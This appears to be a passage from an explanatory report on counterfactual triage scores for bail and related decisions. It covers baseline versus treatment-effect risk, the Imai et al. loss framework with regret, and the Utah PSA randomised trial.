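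Baseline risk also stays relevant when the interventions change. If the county replaces parenting classes with home visits, its estimates of the classes' effects are of little use, but the risk to a child whose family gets neither is the same as before. Coston and colleagues aim to inform people's decisions rather than automate them. A caseworker can combine the model's estimate of baseline risk with her own knowledge of the available services.

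Estimating one potential outcome is also much easier than comparing two. Suppose two groups have baseline risks of 30% and 20%, and help cuts each risk by a fifth, to 24% and 16%. The baseline risks differ by 10 percentage points, but the effects of help, 6 points and 4 points, differ by only 2. For each difference to be twice its standard error, an analyst would need about 150 people without help per group to compare the baseline risks, but about 6,900 with help and 6,900 without it per group to compare the effects.

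In this example, ranking people by baseline risk also puts first those who gain most from help. *Evaluating Treatment Prioritization Rules via Rank-Weighted Average Treatment Effects* (2021) points out that the patients at highest risk may often have the most to gain from preventive treatments. There may also be far more data on risk than on treatment effects, so choosing patients by a good estimate of risk can work better than choosing them by a poor estimate of benefit.

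### High risk does not show that an intervention would help

Napoleon's military surgeon, Dominique-Jean Larrey, treated the most severely wounded soldiers first, rather than in order of arrival. Imai and colleagues contrast this with modern triage, which prioritizes the patients who would benefit most. A soldier with a fatal wound has the highest risk of death without treatment, but an operation would not save him.

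Schools face a similar problem when they predict which students will drop out. Liu and colleagues cite an observational study of Wisconsin's early warning system that suggested it had little or no effect on students' success. A six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University found that advising guided by student data raised graduation by 7 percentage points. The two schemes are too different to compare directly, but the Wisconsin result shows that identifying students at risk may not be enough to help them.

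*Interventions over Predictions* (Barabas, Dinakar and colleagues, 2017) argues more broadly that the central ethical question about criminal justice scores is their purpose, not their bias or accuracy. The earliest assessments, in the 1920s, relied on professionals' evaluations and were meant to identify suitable treatment. In the 1970s, statistical tools replaced these evaluations with fixed facts such as age and criminal history. These facts predict reoffending well, but nobody can change them, so a high score can count against release without suggesting what would make release safer. The PSA uses facts of this kind.

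Later tools added things that can change, such as employment and drug use. But analysts still chose and weighted them by regression, which does not separate causes from symptoms. Barabas and colleagues give the example of heavy policing that causes both more arrests and more resentment of the police. Resentment then predicts arrest, but a course that reduced resentment would not reduce arrests while the policing continued. They want analysts to use machine learning to suggest possible interventions and then test them, preferably in randomised trials. One survey they cite found that only 16% of evaluations of US criminal justice interventions used randomised experiments.

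Their criticism applies most directly to ordinary scores. A counterfactual model of baseline risk is already a causal estimate, although it covers only one decision. Better evidence on interventions would not remove the need for prediction. If a trial shows that supervision works on average, a court with 200 places for 1,000 defendants still has to choose who gets them. The court also doesn't need to know why people miss hearings to measure whether a reminder helps. The argument supports predicting what would happen under each available decision.

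### What detention does to later crime and employment

Barabas and colleagues cite a study in which high bail, which often leads to detention, increased reoffending in the long term. Dobbie, Goldin and Yang (2016) studied detention itself in *The Effects of Pre-Trial Detention on Conviction, Future Crime, and Employment*, comparing defendants assigned almost at random to strict or lenient bail judges. Detention reduced missed hearings and crime before trial but had no detectable effect on future crime. It also made conviction more likely, mainly because more defendants pleaded guilty. Dobbie and colleagues argue that detention weakens a defendant's position in plea negotiations.

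They also found suggestive evidence that detention reduces later employment in the formal sector, and their 2018 published version states this result without the qualification. They think a conviction makes it harder to find such work. As in other studies of this design, the estimates describe defendants whom some judges would detain and others would release, so they may not hold for people every judge would detain.

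The choice of time period can therefore change the apparent value of detention. Suppose a court detains 100 people, which prevents 15 crimes before trial but leads to 15 more over the following two years, as people who lost their jobs struggle to find work. If Y counts only crimes before trial, detention appears very effective. If Y covers the whole period, detention has no net effect on the number of crimes, even though 100 people lost their liberty. A model of baseline risk would not show the later crimes or the lost jobs, because both happen under D = 1.

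### Four kinds of defendant

Imai and colleagues use the four principal strata from the earlier discussion of fairness, but call the "dangerous" stratum "hopeless". Here D = 0 means release without cash bail and D = 1 means cash bail. The table adds two invented groups of 100 defendants.

| Stratum | If released, Y(0) | With cash bail, Y(1) | Group P | Group Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | No crime | No crime | 55 | 45 |
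| Preventable | Crime | No crime | 30 | 5 |
| Backlash | No crime | Crime | 5 | 15 |
| Hopeless | Crime | Crime | 10 | 35 |

A safe defendant might be someone with a steady job who stays out of trouble whatever the judge decides. A preventable defendant would commit a crime if released outright, but not if the judge set bail, whether he paid and had money at stake or stayed in jail because he couldn't pay. A backlash defendant might be unable to pay bail, lose her job while in jail, and later steal because she has no income. A hopeless defendant might pay bail the same afternoon and commit a crime the next week. "Hopeless" refers only to outright release and bail, and a third option, such as drug treatment, might prevent the crime.

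In both groups, 40 people would commit a crime if released, so a perfect model of baseline risk assigns everyone a 40% risk. Cash bail would reduce the number to 15 in group P but raise it to 50 in group Q. The effect of bail on the crime rate is the share of backlash defendants minus the share of preventable ones, which is −25 points in P and +10 points in Q.

### The triage score

A *triage score* estimates the chance that a person belongs to each of the four strata. To turn these chances into a recommendation, someone must also judge how good or bad each decision would be for people in each stratum. The best decision is the one with the highest expected utility.

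Imai and colleagues build the losses from three numbers, measured against a crime by a released defendant, which costs 1:

- c is the cost of imposing cash bail;
- k is the cost of a crime by a defendant on cash bail, between 0 and 1;
- r is the regret of imposing bail on someone who would have committed no crime if released.

They also include regret for releasing someone who would have committed no crime on bail, and set it at r × k. The losses are then:

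| Stratum | Loss if released | Loss with cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | rk | c + r |
| Preventable | 1 + rk | c |
| Backlash | 0 | c + k + r |
| Hopeless | 1 | c + k |

If a judge releases a preventable defendant, the loss is 1 for the crime plus rk because bail would have prevented it. If the judge sets bail for a safe defendant, the loss is c for the bail plus r because it was unnecessary. Releasing a safe defendant also carries a loss of rk, even though nothing went wrong, because the regret terms depend only on whether the other decision would have turned out well.

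Write p₀ for the risk of a crime after release and p₁ for the risk with cash bail. Averaging the losses over the strata and rearranging shows that bail is the better choice when

p₀ − k · p₁ > [c + r(1 − k)] / (1 + r)

The ordinary risk score is the special case in which a decision's loss depends only on Y(0). The safe and backlash rows must then match, and so must the preventable and hopeless rows, which requires k = 0. The rule becomes a threshold for baseline risk, p₀ > (c + r)/(1 + r). A court that uses this rule acts as though a crime committed on cash bail did no harm. This assumption would not matter if bail prevented every crime, because nobody would then belong to the hopeless or backlash strata. Detention prevents nearly all crime outside jail while the defendant is held, but cash bail does not when many people pay it.

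At the other extreme, k = 1 means that a crime is equally bad after either decision. The rule then compares the reduction in risk, p₀ − p₁, with c/(1 + r). If bail itself costs 0.2, the recommendations for the two groups are:

| k | r | Threshold | Group P | Group Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20% | 40%: bail | 40%: bail |
| 0 | 0.5 | 47% | 40%: release | 40%: release |
| 1 | 0 | 20% | 25%: bail | −10%: release |
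| 1 | 0.5 | 13% | 25%: bail | −10%: release |

With k = 0, the groups always receive the same recommendation. With k = 1, the court sets bail only for the group in which it prevents crime.

Baseline risk is enough to rank people correctly if bail cuts everyone's risk by the same proportion. In that case, p₀ − k · p₁ rises steadily with p₀, so the court can find a suitable threshold for baseline risk alone. Groups P and Q don't meet this condition because bail has opposite effects on them.

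### Why the losses have to be additive

Knowing p₀ and p₁ exactly is not enough to determine the sizes of the strata. In group P, p₀ is 40% and p₁ is 15%. In the table, 10% of the group is in the hopeless stratum, but any share from 0% to 15% would fit the same two risks. As that share rises from 0% to 15%, the backlash share falls from 15% to 0% and the preventable share falls from 40% to 25%.

The rule above avoids this difficulty because it needs only p₀ and p₁. Each loss in the table is a sum of terms, each depending on the decision and one potential outcome, so the analyst can average the terms separately. Such losses are called *additive*. *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss* (Koch and Imai, 2026) proves that, under exchangeability and positivity for every decision, the data determine which of two rules has the lower expected loss if and only if the loss is additive.

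Additivity rules out some reasonable value judgments. A doctor may believe that killing a patient who would have survived untreated is worse than failing to save one who needed treatment. To express this, she would have to give extra weight to patients who survive only without treatment, and their number depends on both potential outcomes together. If the judge in group P counted every backlash case twice, the extra loss could come from as many as 15 people or from none. Koch and Imai note an exception when the outcome is yes or no and the intervention never causes harm. In that case, p₀ and p₁ determine the strata, and every such loss becomes additive.

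When there are only two decisions, an additive loss with regret leads to the same choices as some ordinary loss without it. The reason is that an amount which is the same for both decisions can't affect which one is better. Subtracting the regret terms for both potential outcomes from every entry therefore leaves the ranking unchanged, and what remains depends only on the chosen decision and its own outcome. For cash bail, the result is equivalent to charging 1 for a crime after release, k for a crime on bail, and

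c′ = [c + r(1 − k)] / (1 + r)

for bail itself. A judge who feels regret therefore makes the same choices as one who feels none but puts a different price on bail. Regret raises that price when c + k is less than 1 and lowers it when c + k is more than 1, so it doesn't always favour release.

With three or more options, regret can lead to choices that no ordinary loss would produce. Suppose a judge can release, supervise or detain each of two defendants. Both have a 30% risk of committing a crime under supervision and no risk in detention, but the first has a 45% risk if released and the second has an 80% risk. A crime adds 1 to the loss, supervision adds 0.1 and detention adds 0.3, with a further 0.2 if the judge detains someone who would have committed no crime if released.

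| | First defendant | Second defendant |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Supervise | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Detain | 0.41 | 0.34 |

The judge should supervise the first defendant and detain the second. An ordinary loss would rank supervision and detention the same way for both, because the two defendants have the same risks under those decisions. Koch and Imai say that additive losses of this kind reflect both the difficulty and the accuracy of a decision.

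### The Utah trial

Imai and colleagues applied their method to the Utah trial of the PSA. Unlike the Dane County trial, it randomised defendants instead of cases, so judges saw the PSA either every time a given defendant was arrested or never. The data contain 9,855 cases, but the researchers analysed only each defendant's first arrest.

The paper file for each Utah case included an affidavit, a paragraph or two by a police officer, almost always the arresting officer, describing what had happened. The researchers used these texts to adjust for reasons for the judges' decisions that don't appear in a criminal record. They had an open language model reproduce each affidavit word for word and recorded the model's internal numerical representation of the text. Another neural network compressed this representation into a short summary for predicting both the judge's decision and the defendant's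 outcome. The researchers then included the summary in the doubly robust estimate along with the defendant's other features. Adjusting for every word directly would have left few comparable cases and made the judges' decisions almost perfectly predictable, which would violate positivity.

The next table shows how much stricter the judges were than the PSA. Each column adds up to 100% of the cases in that group:

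| PSA recommendation and judge's decision | Judge without the PSA | Judge with the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| PSA recommends release; judge releases | 13.3% | 18.0% |
| PSA recommends release; judge sets cash bail | 52.7% | 46.1% |
| PSA does not recommend release; judge releases | 5.0% | 5.6% |
| PSA does not recommend release; judge sets cash bail | 29.0% | 30.3% |

The 52.7% and 46.1% are shares of *all* cases. Among cases in which the PSA recommended release, judges set cash bail 80% of the time when they did not see the PSA and 72% of the time when they did. The underlying counts imply about 9,860 cases, so the table seems to include repeat arrests.

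Defendants given cash bail had more new arrests or citations than those released. In the group without the PSA, among defendants for whom it would have recommended release, the two-year rates were 14.0% for those given cash bail and 9.8% for those released. The difference doesn't show that bail caused crime, because judges may have set bail for riskier people.

The randomised comparison between the two groups is more informative. With only two decisions, the average loss in each group, apart from an amount that is the same for both, is proportional to

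P(released, new crime) + k · P(bail, new crime) + c′ · P(bail)

and every probability here is on record. Multiplying the shares in the table by the published rates of new crime gives:

| | Without the PSA | With the PSA | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash bail | 81.7% | 76.4% | −5.3 points |
| Release followed by new crime | 2.2% | 3.0% | +0.8 |
| Cash bail followed by new crime | 14.1% | 14.1% | 0.0 |

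Seeing the PSA is therefore worthwhile if avoiding 5.3 bail orders matters more than avoiding 0.8 crimes after release, which is true when c′, the weight of a bail order relative to a crime, is above about 0.16. Without regret, c′ equals c, the weight on bail itself. With k = 0 and r = 0.5, c′ is at least 0.33, so seeing the PSA is worthwhile even if c = 0. With k = 1 and the same regret, it is worthwhile only if c exceeds about 0.24.

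These raw figures are imprecise. With k = 0, chance alone could put the break-even price anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.3. With k = 1, the calculation also includes crimes by people on bail, and the range widens to run from below zero to above 0.4. Including outcomes under bail makes the estimate more relevant to a court but also less certain.

The published analysis adjusts for defendants' features and tests many combinations of costs. It finds that a higher cost of bail favours giving judges the PSA. Raising r from 0 to 0.1 tends to widen the range of costs for which the PSA is better, but further increases have less effect. A higher k usually favours the PSA too, but the pattern reverses for violent crime when regret is excluded. For some combinations, neither system is clearly better.

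Imai and colleagues also looked for the best decision tree with at most two levels of questions. For missed hearings with r = 0.1, the best tree set bail much less often when k was high than when it was zero. This can happen because raising k from 0 to 1 reduces p₀ − k · p₁ by p₁ and the threshold by r/(1 + r), about 9 percentage points here. Bail therefore becomes less attractive for anyone with more than about a 9% risk of missing a hearing on bail. With r = 1, the same change would make bail more attractive for anyone whose risk on bail was below 50%.

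This work evaluates decisions but does not provide a score that a court could use. Imai and colleagues state that they did not develop a triage score for any particular setting.

### Who sets the costs

The same trial results can count for or against the PSA depending on c, k and r, so whoever chooses these numbers strongly influences the conclusion. Imai and colleagues say that decision-makers should choose them to reflect their own values, and that any real use would require carefully finding out what those values are. But a judge, a county government, a victim and a defendant may disagree about how harmful a week in jail is. Dobbie and colleagues' findings on guilty pleas and employment suggest that much of this harm falls on the defendant, who is unlikely to be consulted about the numbers.

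The ordinary risk score doesn't avoid this problem. A court that sets bail whenever baseline risk exceeds 25% has also chosen how much weight to give the burden of bail, and within this framework it has set k to zero, probably without anyone discussing it. The triage framework at least makes such choices explicit. An analyst could report the range of weights over which a conclusion holds, and leave elected officials to defend a choice within that range.

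### Whether regret should count

Gelman and Mikhaeil object to counterfactual utilities with an example based on Russian roulette. A player must choose between a gun that kills with probability 1/6 and one that kills with probability 1/7. The player's utility counts only cases in which the player survives but would have died with the other gun. Each such case counts as 1 if the player chose the more dangerous gun and 1/2 if the player chose the safer one. If the two outcomes are independent, 5/42 of players would survive only with the dangerous gun and 6/42 only with the safer one. The expected utility is then 5/42 for the dangerous gun and 3/42 for the safer one, so a player maximizing this utility would choose the gun that is more likely to kill.

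Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026) reply in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* that a choice based on the same numbers can make sense in court. Suppose 1/6 of defendants would be arrested again after release and 1/7 with cash bail. If each defendant's outcomes under the two decisions are independent, bail prevents a new arrest for about 14% of defendants and causes one for about 12%. A judge who thinks it much worse for the state to cause harm than to fail to prevent it could reasonably choose release.

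The roulette result depends on the assumption of independence, which no data could confirm. If bail never caused a new arrest, it would prevent one for 1/42 of defendants, or 2.4%, and bail would be the better decision under the same utility. The utility in the example is also not additive, so the triage framework excludes it. In that framework, if a crime is equally bad after either decision and bail has no downside of its own, the threshold is zero for every value of r, and the rule is always to choose the decision with the lower risk.

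Critics have also argued that preferences based on regret can be inconsistent, such as favouring A over B, B over C and C over A. Koch and colleagues accept that this can happen when someone compares only the outcomes that occur and regret depends on which options are available. They prove that the preferences satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice if people instead compare complete sets of potential outcomes. This answers the objection, but consistent preferences can still be a bad basis for public decisions.

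The harder question for a judge is whether detention is worse for someone who would have committed no crime than for someone who would have. The regret term implies that it is. Many people would agree, but the second defendant has not committed the crime yet, and a court that presumes innocence might value both defendants' liberty equally. It could do so by setting r to zero and choosing a higher c. When the only options are release and bail, this can lead to the same decisions as the regret term, so a court can often avoid the dispute. It may have to take a position if it can also order supervision or choose among several levels of bail.

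### Whether the researchers saw everything the judges saw

Estimating p₁ for the defendants whom judges released, and p₀ for those given bail, requires assuming exchangeability for both potential outcomes. This assumption is more plausible in Utah than in most courts because the researchers obtained the files that the judges read. But judges could also search criminal records online, and the results of those searches, which are not among the features listed in the analysis, could be an unmeasured confounder. The summary of the affidavit could also omit a detail that mattered.

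As in Dane County, the comparison between judges with and without the PSA does not depend on this assumption when there are only two decisions, but the best decision tree does, as would any triage score built from the same records. If judges gave bail to people who were riskier than their recorded features suggest, the model would overestimate p₁ and underestimate p₀, making bail look less effective than it is.

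A trial that randomised the intervention itself would remove the problem. Harvard Impact Labs' *Triage Scores* describes plans to build such scores and test them in randomised trials with two partners. A prosecutor's office in Norfolk, Virginia, would use them when deciding whether to offer a plea bargain. Philadelphia Legal Assistance, which gives free legal help to people on low incomes, would use them to find child custody cases that clients are likely to win only with a lawyer's individual help. The organisation has more requests than it can meet, so it could assign some places by lottery without helping fewer people. It could then use its records to compare how similar clients fared with and without a lawyer.
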